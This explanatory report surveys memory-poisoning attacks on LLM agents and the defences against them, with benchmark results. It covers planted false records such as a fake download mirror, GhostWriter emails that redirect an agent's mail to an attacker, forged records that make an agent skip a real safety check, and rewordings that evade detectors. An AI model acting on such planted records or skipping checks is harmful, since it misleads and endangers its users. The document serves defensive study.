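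Open commands are also the easiest attacks to find. Microsoft advises companies to look for links to AI assistants that contain words like "remember", "trusted", "future" and "cite". If it collected its own examples in a similar way, it would have found almost only open commands. Such a search would miss the false mirror in the mapping library's documentation, because that attack involves no link to an assistant and needs none of those words.

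A user who checked the agent's memory might miss a planted note too. Somebody who finds a note saying they are 102 years old will know something is wrong, but a note giving the address of a download server looks like something the agent should have saved. Even if the user discovered the address was false, it would be hard to prove an attack, since outdated documentation and honest mistakes can leave the same kind of note.

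With promotional content, it isn't always clear that there has been an attack. One of the sales pitches Microsoft found, which it altered to hide the company's identity, reads like an ordinary product description with the word "Remember" in front. If an agent read the same description on the company's website and decided on its own to save it, the description would also end up in the agent's memory, but the company wouldn't have hidden anything.

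## Can an agent be made more careful about what it saves?

If a check stops a false record before the agent saves it, the record can't return in later sessions. Developers have six main options for admission control, which they can combine:

| Check | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower save policy | Whole categories, such as anything the user didn't say | True facts in the same category |
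| Judge model | Text that sounds like an order or an obvious risk | A model call for every candidate, and some false alarms |
| Scores on several criteria | Trivial, repetitive or unsupported candidates | Some useful memories that score badly |
| Comparison with existing memories | Claims that contradict a stored record | Genuine changes, which also contradict old records |
| Waiting area | Claims that later evidence contradicts | Delay, since the agent can't use a true fact while it waits |
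| User's confirmation | False statements about the user | Interruptions, and questions the user can't answer |

An agent that saved only what its user said would leave out the false mirror, but also the Python requirement. The other checks are meant to tell these two kinds of note apart.

A benchmark by Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compares several of them on 1,227 cases and ten models. The benchmark shares the name *MemPoison* with the attack but is unrelated to it. The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted.

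| Defence | All cases | One false record | Claim split over several records | Record that matters only in a certain task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Judge model | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Several defences combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

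The consistency check worked best on single records, such as a false notice that a company's server had moved. It did worse when the attacker split the claim across several records. Accuracy without planted memories stayed within a percentage point of the undefended 94.4%. But those runs only left out the planted memory, so they don't show whether a check would also block a genuine notice that a server had moved.

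How well a judge model detects an attack also depends heavily on the attack's wording. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with shared memories by redirecting them from one patient, drug or product to another. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, caught 68–83% of the malicious records when the attacker used MINJA's instructions. When the attacker stated the same redirection as a short fact about the database, the judge caught at most 7%, and the attack still succeeded in 57–91% of tests. A judge told to look for that kind of note caught every variant, but also flagged every legitimate note about merged records.

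### GhostWriter

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studies an agent that works as an office assistant and reads its user's email and calendar. In the paper's GhostWriter attack, an outside attacker sends a message containing false information, such as a colleague's new email address, and the agent saves it. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the agent recalls the false address and sends the email to the attacker. The attacker can't see the agent's memory or control the user's requests, but can word the message to resemble requests the user is likely to make.

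The researchers wrote 16 scenarios, each with a blunt version that gave orders and a polite version that stated false facts or made requests. One polite email introduces a new colleague who handles records and asks the team to include her on emails about contracts. The polite versions therefore fall between prompt injection and a pure selection attack. When asked to look for prompt injection, ChatGPT caught 85% of the blunt versions but only 6% of the polite ones.

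The tests covered five memory systems, including A-MEM and Mem0, and four models. Each agent first built a memory from a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar invitations. With no defence, the agents saved the polite messages about 98% of the time and acted on them about 60% of the time. The 60% figure appears to cover only cases where the agent had recalled the planted memory, so the attack's overall success rate would be somewhat lower.

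### AM-Sentry's three save policies

The same researchers built a defence, AM-Sentry, with three save policies of increasing strictness and an optional screen when the agent recalls memories. Under the loosest policy, S1, a model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the information will be useful later.

Under S2, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for its origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness to future tasks (utility). The software then calculates two numbers:

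usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The software saves the candidate if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the software rejects it. But a plain fact has a type score of 0, so its vulnerability is 0 whoever sent it. If the model considers the fact essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6 even with no trust. S2 would therefore save the false mirror.

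The strictest policy, S3, uses a checklist of seven items. A model scores each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer or more useful candidates, and the system then takes three steps:

1. It rejects the candidate if the vulnerability item scores below 0.6. On this item, 1 means no potential for harm and 0 means the memory could change the agent's behaviour.
2. It averages the scores for sensitivity and source, and separately averages those for contradiction, instruction, verifiability and justification. It multiplies the first average by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, adds the results, and rejects the candidate if the total is below 0.4.
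3. A second model receives the scores and details of the source. It looks for signs that the text manipulated the first model, and can still reject the candidate.

Suppose the false mirror comes from a stranger's page and scores 0, the lowest possible, for source, 0.5 for verifiability and 1 for the other items in step 2. These invented scores give 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.65, well above the limit. S3 can therefore stop the false mirror only if the first model recognizes in step 1 that a download address could do harm, or if the second model intervenes. A cautious model might also reject the genuine Python requirement, because it too could change the agent's behaviour.

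### Attack success and lost usefulness

If a planted record gets saved, AM-Sentry's recall screen can still stop it. A model drops any recalled memory that is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or comes from an untrusted source and contains instructions or a claim the model can't verify.

The table shows the averages and ranges that Torres and colleagues report for the polite emails. The figures without the screen are for planted memories that the agent saved, while those with the screen are for attacks that changed what the agent did. The last column describes the effect on A-MEM, using a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones.

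| Policy | Screen | Attack success | Lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Off | Saved: about 80% on DeepSeek, 97% on GPT, nearly all on Gemini | Little, except on Llama, which blocked many genuine memories |
| S2 | Off | Saved: 70–84% on Gemini, 71% or more on GPT, similar to S1 on DeepSeek | Little, and some answers improved |
| S3 | Off | Saved: 15% on average, but 77% on Llama | Usually 0.01–0.04 |
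| S1 | On | Acted on: about the same as S2 with the screen | Usually 0.01–0.04 |
| S2 | On | Acted on: about the same as S1 with the screen | Usually 0.01–0.04 |
| S3 | On | Acted on: below 12% on average, but 20% on Llama | Usually 0.01–0.04 |

The screen's contribution is hard to judge from the table. If agents had acted on 60% of the 15% that S3 let through, the attack would have succeeded about 9% of the time without the screen. The screen may therefore have added little to S3 on the three stronger models. It probably helped more on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the checklist badly.

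The agent lost little usefulness in this test, but most of what an office assistant needs to remember comes from its user and known colleagues. An agent that learns mainly from unfamiliar websites could lose more. ExpeL, a memory system that stores past actions as examples, also tended to do worse as the policies became stricter. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

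### A-MAC and its five criteria

A-MAC, the admission check that Zhang and colleagues proposed in March 2026, aims to improve the quality of memory, not to stop attacks. It gives each candidate five scores from 0 to 1:

- **Utility:** a model rates how useful the information is likely to be.
- **Confidence:** the software measures how much of the candidate's wording appears in the same order earlier in the conversation. This should catch details that the model invented.
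- **Novelty:** this is 1 minus the candidate's cosine similarity to the closest existing memory.
- **Recency:** the score starts at 1 and halves about every 69 hours.
- **Type:** simple rules favour lasting information, such as preferences, over passing states.

A-MAC multiplies each score by a weight learned from labelled conversations, adds the results, and saves the candidate if the total is at least 0.55. In a test on ordinary conversations, it kept 97.2% of the memories worth keeping, but only 41.7% of what it saved was worth keeping. A-MEM kept all the memories worth keeping, but they made up only 37.1% of what it saved. A-MAC took about 2.6 seconds per candidate, nearly all of it for the model call that rates utility.

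An attacker can raise the utility and type scores just by wording a claim so that it sounds useful and lasting. Confidence is also easy to raise if the system counts web pages as part of the conversation. A false sentence that the memory writer copies exactly then gets the highest confidence score, because the score only measures whether the words appeared. Anything the agent has just read automatically gets a high recency score. Novelty is the hardest to control, since it depends on what the agent already remembers.

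The example below uses invented scores and gives each criterion an equal weight of 0.2, because the paper doesn't list the learned weights.

| Candidate | Utility | Confidence | Novelty | Recency | Type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: the library needs Python 3.11+ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Planted: the official mirror is at the attacker's address | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.78 |

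A-MAC would save both. The genuine note has a lower confidence score because the memory writer shortened the original sentence. Since the planted note scores at least as high on every criterion, no choice of weights could make A-MAC save the genuine note and reject the planted one. A developer would have to add a criterion that the attacker's wording can't satisfy, such as where the claim came from.

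A-MAC could help a planted note replace a true one. When a new candidate is very similar to an existing memory but differs in content, the system keeps the higher-scoring version and merges the two. In the GhostWriter tests, A-MAC saved 84% of the planted messages on average. It saved the fewest, 54%, with DeepSeek, which rated the planted emails as less useful.

### A-MemGuard's comparison of reasoning

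A-MemGuard compares memories when the agent recalls them, so it can catch a record that looked harmless when the agent saved it. A model works out separately what each recalled memory implies for the user's request. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of connected items and drops any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent checks its plan against similar lessons, which makes it less likely to repeat a mistake and save the result as a new example.

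*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces attack success by over 95%. In its tests with AgentPoison, that figure describes the attack's success at getting the health-records agent to recall poisoned memories, which fell from 100% to about 2% or less. End-to-end success fell from 100% to between 6% and 36% for the same agent, and from 28–54% to 18–43% for a question-answering agent. Accuracy on ordinary health-record questions changed little in two of four set-ups but fell by 10 to 12 percentage points in the other two.

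The method needs several relevant memories to compare. In one health-records setup, attacks succeeded 42% of the time when the agent recalled two memories, but 4% when it recalled eight. Each extra memory also adds work to every query. By contrast, *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes a check for unusual entries that runs once, before saving, and takes about 2 milliseconds.

Later tests of A-MemGuard gave mixed results. Chen, Gao and colleagues found that it flagged 75.6% of the planted records their agent recalled, but also 44.9% of the genuine ones. *SMSR* (2026) tested a simplified version that compared the model's answers with and without memory, and used the answer without memory if they differed. This held attack success to 3.8%. However, the test concerned a fictional company's policies, which the model couldn't know without memory, so the check always flagged the false answers and would presumably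 have flagged true ones too. PipePoison attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time against A-MemGuard.

When only one record is relevant, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare it with. Pan and colleagues had to skip the comparison in such cases when they adapted it for their own tests.

### When one attacker writes all the evidence

A-MemGuard assumes that most memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* tested that assumption by planting three of its forged records of safety checks and then adding supporting ones over ten rounds. The health-records agent skipped the real check in all 50 trials on each of three models, with or without A-MemGuard. The defence did slightly better where the agent also saw other evidence, reducing attack success from 52% to 46% in question answering and from 48% to 38% in shopping. The attacker needed direct write access to memory, and used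 it to label the records as the agent's own.

The same paper proposes a filter that checks each record for signs of forged reasoning before the agent saves it. The filter stopped every attack on the health-records agent and accepted all 326 genuine records. But its list of suspicious phrases came from the attack's templates, and it gave no significant protection when an attacker who knew the filter reworded the records.

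Agreement between sources is still useful evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three unrelated websites has a one-in-ten chance of naming the wrong mirror. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If one person wrote all three pages, it is still one in ten. A rule that requires three agreeing sources before saving a claim would therefore make an attacker write only two more pages, and it would exclude true claims that have a single source.

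*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a cryptographic signature can prove that an authorized part of the system wrote a record, but not that the record is true. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, looks instead for signs of coordination in metadata, the information stored about each record. This could expose an attacker who uses a few accounts to add many records.

An agent can also create false corroboration by itself. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes Louck's work on how a trusted tool can repeat an untrusted claim and make it seem more authoritative. For example, an agent might copy the false mirror's address from a web page into a project file and later treat the file as a second source.

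### Waiting and asking the user

Holding a new record in quarantine gives the agent time to find independent evidence before it relies on the claim. OWASP's Agent Memory Guard can do this with suspicious records, according to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense*. Vectorize dropped this option from its own product, which allows, edits or blocks a record immediately. Waiting helps only if somebody reviews the record or new evidence arrives. If the agent needs the fact in its next session, a long delay has much the same effect as rejecting it.

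The user can do that review, as with Hermes's approval setting, but users can judge claims about themselves more easily than download addresses. If they are asked too often, they may also approve records without reading them.

The wording of the request matters too, since MPBench's conditional attacks exploit a "yes" that the user meant for something else. Lin and colleagues describe a stricter design, PerMIT, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. Approving a server's address for downloads would not authorize the agent to send private files there. The user still has to decide whether the address is genuine, which is easier if the request shows which page it came from.

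## Does ranking memories by trust protect the agent?

A false record that passes every check when it is saved must still reach the model in a later session to affect the agent. Trust-aware retrieval is meant to block it at that stage by ranking records on both relevance and the trust assigned to their sources, much as TrustRank did for web pages.

Suppose an agent has three notes that bear on setting up the map project. The user told it which folder to use, while the documentation page supplied both the genuine Python requirement and the false mirror. The system gives the user's statement a trust score of 0.9 and both notes from the page 0.2. A retriever could use these scores in four ways:

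| Rule | What the retriever does | Effect on the two notes from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Added trust term | Adds a weighted trust score to the similarity score | Both lose the same number of points |
| Threshold | Drops every record whose trust is below a fixed level | Both disappear if the level is above 0.2 |
| Decay with age | Lowers a record's trust as it gets older | Both fade together, and so does the user's statement |
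| Slot limit | Lets untrusted records fill only a fixed number of places | If there is one place, the note closer to the query gets it |

The trust scores can't distinguish the Python requirement from the false mirror, because both came from the same page. They can only give the user's statement an advantage over the page's claims. An agent that learns mostly from its user can therefore benefit more from these rules than one that learns mostly from the web.

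### Genuine records as a defence

Genuine records can partly protect an agent without any trust score. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested the MINJA attack, which tries to make a health-records agent look up the wrong patient. They tested it first with an empty memory, then with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

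| Model | Empty memory | Genuine records, 3 recalled | 5 recalled | 10 recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6–7% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 13% | 27% |

This agent's retriever compares questions by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, not by using embeddings. The final question named only the targeted patient, so genuine questions about that patient resembled it more than the attacker's questions did, since those named two patients. When the agent retrieved more records, the planted ones appeared in its context again.

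Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to poison, but earlier tests showed that size alone gives little protection. Their own test also covered just one pair of patients and one final question. PipePoison usually succeeded even against stores that held the true answers. Genuine records help when they outrank the planted ones, but an attacker who can choose the wording can often prevent that.

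### A trust score that kept nothing, then kept the attacks

The same researchers then built a defence that gives each candidate record a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model rated the record's relevance and the safety of its code, and the system compared the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset. The system also looked for phrases that redirect one patient to another, and could run the code again in isolation. It saved only records with high trust. At recall, it lowered the trust of older records, dropped any that fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by similarity and trust together.

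With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates it scored, so it kept attacks out of memory but stored nothing else either. The candidates' average trust score was 0.28 and the highest was 0.4.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidate records, and 54 of those were attacks. Every accepted record had a trust score of 1.0, and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that developers need to calibrate the threshold carefully. A lower threshold would have let the first agent remember something, but no threshold could have separated the attacks from the harmless records that the second agent accepted, because they all had the same score. The test also favoured the defence by giving it a dataset of correct answers to check against, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

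The recall stage removed no memories for either agent. The first agent had nothing to recall, and in a simulation for the second, a threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 records. The researchers had hoped that decay would let a poisoned memory recover over time, but neither run tested this.

Decay could also help an attacker. Suppose trust halves every 30 days and the retriever drops memories with a trust score below 0.3. The score of a statement the user made 60 days ago has fallen from 0.9 to 0.225, so the retriever drops it but keeps a planted note that the agent saved today with a score of 0.4.

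### Trust based on wording, behaviour or channel

The 54 attacks scored well because the guard model judged their content, which the attacker controls. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in a model that estimated reliability from a statement's wording. The model gave confidently phrased false claims an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

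A system could instead judge writers by their past behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes giving each agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score that rises and falls with its behaviour. In one test, an agent behaved well and then began adding contradictory records, and its trust score fell by 72%. But the system stores each record with the writer's score at the time of writing, so the first false records would be stored with the high score the writer had earned earlier.

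The third option is to base trust on the channel a memory came through, such as the user's own messages or a web page. Singh scores both the channel and the wording and uses the lower score, so confident phrasing can't raise a claim's trust above its channel's score.

Singh tested the rule in a simulated memory that keeps a probability for each possible answer to a question. If there are two possible answers, a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds of its answer by r / (1 − r). At r = 0.2 this is 0.25, so repeating the claim makes the agent believe it less. Fifty false claims from a channel with a trust of 0.2 never overturned a belief that four trusted claims had established, while a simple majority count always switched to the false answer. At r = 0.6, each claim multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 50 of them would overturn almost any earlier belief. In the tests, the protection failed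 once the channel's trust rose above about 0.55.

The same calculation also penalizes honest sources that have low trust scores. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust score of 0.3, the agent's accuracy on contradictory evidence fell from 100% to 54%.

Tests in which the label matches the attack perfectly don't show how many useful records with the same label the agent would lose. *Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that an injection attack succeeded about 80% of the time when the memory's scoring had no provenance term and never when it had one. The paper calls the zero rate "structural rather than statistical", because the system scored every injected record below the trust threshold. A rule that blocks every record with a certain label will stop every attack that carries it, however many useful records it also blocks.

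### Plain false statements in LongMemEval

Karunanidhi measured both sides in August 2026 on Aegis, an open-source memory system made by the author's company, Quantify Labs. Most of the results were unfavorable to Aegis.

The attack used 120 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. For each one, a language model generated a plausible wrong answer and three short chat exchanges that stated it using the question's key words. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange gave the number as 15. None of the 360 planted records contained an instruction or a trigger phrase, and nobody tuned them against the retriever. They made up about 1.2% of the stored records.

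Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. Karunanidhi expresses this as utility retained, the share of a memory's normal usefulness that survives an attack, which here is 0.300 / 0.850 = 35%. Attack success rates alone can hide this loss, because an agent that answers "I don't know" to everything has an attack success rate of zero but retains no utility.

Before saving anything, Aegis checks its structure, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting injections, and in some cases uses a language model to classify it. These checks rejected none of the 360 planted records. The same pipeline caught 83.2% of the hidden instructions in a standard test set, so it wasn't a weak detector in general. The paper's abstract reports that figure alongside a false alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text full of suspicious words, but the 1.5% comes from a version without the language model, and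 that version caught 62.0% of the hidden instructions. The full version's false alarm rate on such text was 3.5%, compared with 42.8% for two widely used detectors.

Karunanidhi argues, as Dash and colleagues did, that the text alone gives a detector too little information. *SMSR* offers a proof of a similar limit, but the proof assumes that the filter accepts any fluent text on the right subject, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

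The attack had a large advantage because Aegis stored each exchange as written, so no memory writer could drop or reword the false claim. The attacker also knew what the user would later ask. The drop to 35% therefore measures the effect of planted records once an agent has saved them, not how often an attack from a stranger's web page would succeed.

### The margin between trust and similarity

Aegis ranks records with an added trust term:

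score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + other terms

The weights w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The other terms cover such things as a record's age and past usefulness, and we can treat them as equal for the records being compared. The genuine conversations had a trust of 0.7 and the planted records had 0, so a planted record lost 0.7 × w_t compared with a genuine one. To make up for this penalty, it had to be more similar to the query by at least

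margin = (0.7 × w_t) / w_s

A trust penalty can therefore outweigh a record's advantage in similarity only when that advantage is smaller than the penalty divided by the similarity weight. The planted records, which were worded like the questions, scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence.

| Setting | w_s | w_t | Trust penalty | Margin | Planted record ranked first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
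| Trust term off | – | – | – | – | 100% | 0.300 |
| As shipped | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.175 | 87% | 0.317 |
| Corrected | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.544 | 2% | 0.475 |

At the shipped setting, the attacker's gain of 0.32 exceeded the margin of 0.175, and the defence had no statistically detectable effect. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition and concedes that this short calculation would have revealed the problem. The corrected margin of 0.544 kept planted records out of first place, and accuracy rose to 0.475, or 56% of its normal level.

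### What the stronger weight excluded

The corrected penalty of 0.245 is more than half of the 0.45 points that similarity can contribute. Suppose the Python requirement came from an untrusted page and matches the query perfectly, with a similarity of 1. It scores 0.45, so a trusted note with a similarity of 0.5 ranks above it, with a score of 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.47.

The retriever returned 15 records, so one such note wouldn't matter. But each question's store held roughly 250 exchanges, nearly all trusted, and enough of the trusted ones were moderately similar to the question to fill all 15 places.

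In the first experiment, only planted records carried the untrusted label, so Karunanidhi built two more versions of the benchmark. In one, about 94% of the untrusted records were harmless exchanges that didn't contain the answers. The other had no attack, but the exchanges containing the answers carried the untrusted label.

| Untrusted records | Accuracy without the trust term | Accuracy with the corrected weight |
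|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler and planted records | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| The answers themselves, with no attack | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

Out of 120 questions, the corrected weight raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 84 (an accuracy of 0.7000) in the first version and cut it from 103 to 5 in the second. The gain in the first version overstates the defence's benefit, because the defence also removed harmless filler that could only distract the model. In the second version, no record containing an answer reached the model, and it nearly always replied that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a false answer.

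Few agents would get all their answers from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi estimates that the loss is proportional, so an agent with 10% of its answers in untrusted records would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. According to Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Cerruti and colleagues independently found that filtering records by source reduced unauthorized actions but also cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

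The stronger weight may even have excluded harmless untrusted records more often than planted ones. Planted records still filled 8.8% of the places in the first experiment, or about 1.3 out of 15 per question, while harmless untrusted records filled none in the later versions. Harmless text doesn't repeat the wording of a future question, so it lacks the extra similarity that got some of the planted records through.

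Karunanidhi concludes that an added trust term has no usable setting under these conditions, but tested only two settings. A margin of 0.35 would also have beaten an attacker who gained 0.32, and it would have excluded fewer honest records. It would still have ranked those honest records below any trusted record whose similarity was within 0.35 of theirs, and a more careful attacker could probably gain more than 0.32. The exact weights matter less than the spread of similarities in a given store, which the developer can't know in advance.

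### Would a slot limit work better?

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the added term with a limit on how many places untrusted records may fill. Planted records couldn't exceed that limit however similar they were to the query, and a legitimate untrusted record could still get in. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this, but the published results allow a rough assessment.

A limit of three or more wouldn't have affected the attack. Without a defence, planted records filled 20% of the 15 places, so all three reached the model for every question.

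Crowding out wasn't the main problem either. In the version with harmless filler, genuine evidence reached the model for 99% of the questions even without a defence, yet accuracy was only 0.3167. The model usually failed to give the right answer even when it received the true record along with the false ones. Guaranteeing places for trusted records doesn't help much when those records already reach the model.

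A limit of one would leave the model with less false material. But the corrected weight had already reduced the planted records to an average of 1.3 per question, and accuracy recovered only to 0.475. The number of planted records may vary widely between questions, so this result is only weak evidence of what a limit of one would achieve.

The limit also doesn't protect honest untrusted records from planted ones. Both compete for the same few slots, and only their similarity to the query decides which are chosen. If the false mirror matches the query better than the Python requirement does, it takes the only slot. A slot limit can prevent the total loss that the stronger weight caused, but the model still needs a way to choose between conflicting records.

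### Showing the model where a record came from

A trust label that the model can see might help it choose among memories. Motwani tested this in November 2026 on a simulated office assistant that paid suppliers and sent reports over 60 sessions. Some documents contained false payment details or instructions to copy material to an outsider. In one condition, the model saw whether each record was trusted. In another, the software also enforced the label, so an untrusted record couldn't start an action until the user confirmed it.

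| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Done without asking: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
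| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The last three columns show how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack. With enforcement, each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the agent remembered it as the user's own statement. This is much less disruptive than losing the fact. Showing labels without enforcing them was often more disruptive than enforcement, because the system merged trusted and untrusted records and marked the result as untrusted.

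In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted record and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. The failures came when the model had only untrusted records. Labels could therefore provide protection that a slot limit lacks, but only if the agent has a trusted record on the subject, which it often won't for something like a download server.

This test was easier than Karunanidhi's in one respect. The retriever found records by exact topic name, so clever wording couldn't make planted records more likely to be retrieved. The attacks also used fixed templates, and the user was a program that approved every correct value and one in ten false ones. When the program approved half of the false values, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

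### Matching a record's authority to its use

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an untrusted record can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. For example, an agent can safely report that a web page claims the company has approved a product, but it shouldn't treat the claim as company policy.

Their system gives each record one of five levels of authority, in ascending order: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A claim from a web page can only be a description, whatever its wording. A model then decides which level a request needs, and the retriever ranks only records at or above that level. The web page's claim is therefore available for a request to report what the page claimed, but not for one that depends on the user's preferences.

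The researchers tested this on MPBench with four models. Attack success here is the share of cases in which the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted claim. Recall is the share of the user's explicit "remember this" requests that the agent later honoured.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–49.8% | 71.5–79.5% |
| TMA-NM, which limits a record's authority by its origin | 0.5–2.7% | 2.0–9.6% |
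| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83.1–86.3% |

TMA-NM stopped slightly more attacks on most of the models but lost nearly everything the user had asked the agent to keep. SAFE-Mem improved on the undefended agent. Part of that improvement may come from giving the model more material, since SAFE-Mem retrieves four records and four passages of original text, while the other systems retrieve only four records.

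SAFE-Mem could still repeat the false mirror. If the user asks which mirror the documentation lists as official, a description-level record is enough for the agent to answer, and it will report the attacker's address. This test doesn't count that as a successful attack, but the user may well act on the answer. SAFE-Mem is stricter about tool calls and blocks any call containing an address that comes only from description-level records. This would prevent the agent from downloading software from the false mirror, but also from using the genuine one if the agent had only read about it on a web page.

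### Retrieval defences that ignore the source

Trustworthy memory search, a design from June 2026, scores records by how well they suit the current task rather than by who wrote them. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory store and the model. MemGate compares the embeddings of the query and a record, and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each position in the record's embedding. The system multiplies each position by its number, then recalculates the cosine similarity between the record and the query.

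For example, a query about a work email might have the embedding (3, 4, 0), and a note about the user's health might have (4, 0, 3). Their similarity is 12 / 25 = 0.48. If MemGate multiplies the first number in the note's embedding by 0.25, the embedding becomes (1, 0, 3) and the similarity falls to 0.19, so the note probably no longer reaches the model.

With MemGate, OpenClaw running GPT-4o-mini misused memories from an unrelated part of the user's life in 3.5% of answers, down from 27.0%. Attempts to make harmful requests look innocent by planting a suitable background story succeeded 4.4% of the time, down from 16.8%. The agent's score on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, rose from 38.9 to 40.8, and a typical search took 1.59 seconds instead of 1.47.

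In these tests, the records came from the user, who was either honest or trying to get around the model's safety rules. No outsider planted false facts. MemGate would probably do little against such an attack, because a note naming the false mirror is as relevant to a request to download the library as a note naming the real one. MemGate works only from embeddings, and those of the two notes may be nearly identical.

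Instead, a general language model could judge whether each recalled memory is trustworthy by reading its text. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested how such a filter affects an agent that is not under attack. The model saw neither the memory's source nor the user's question. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them, and 26 of the other 48 were relevant. Accuracy did not detectably fall, though a drop of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not have seen how often the filter withheld good evidence.

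*SMSR* uses random sampling and a majority vote at recall instead of judging individual records. After a signature check removes records from unauthorized writers, the system takes the 20 closest matches, picks a random sample of five, and has the model answer from those. It does this five times and uses the majority answer. If one of the 20 records is planted, each sample has a one-in-four chance of including it. The probability that at least three of the five samples include it is 10.4%, so the attack can succeed at most that often. In tests it succeeded 8.0% of the time.

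That protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With three planted records among 20, the limit rises to 68.4%, and in a smaller store with three among 13, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. Karunanidhi's attack used three planted records per question. The random draws also leave out useful records, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The vote also depends on a judge that sorts the answers into correct, malicious and neither. If an agent could reliably do that for a download address, it would have little need for the vote.

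## Can an agent keep a reliable record of where a memory came from?

A rule that ranks or restricts memories by source only works if each memory's source can be identified. This is easy when the agent saves a sentence straight from a web page. It is harder once the agent has reworded the sentence, merged it with others or drawn a conclusion from it, because the result is a new record written by the agent.

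### From a stranger's page to the agent's own note

Suppose the agent reads the documentation page that names the false mirror, and the system correctly labels the page as untrusted. The agent sets up the map project and ends the session by saving a summary as its own note: "Map project set up, library installed from the official mirror", followed by the attacker's address. The store lists the agent as the author and the note doesn't mention the web page, so in a later session a rule against trusting web content won't be applied to the note.

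Researchers call it laundering when a saved memory makes an outsider's content look more authoritative than it is. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when a memory writer has no instructions to track sources. They tested six small open models on scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks. In 96–100% of the malicious cases, the saved memory presented the outsider's content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. The attacks succeeded in only 5–49% of cases, depending on the model, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the memory still records where its content came from.

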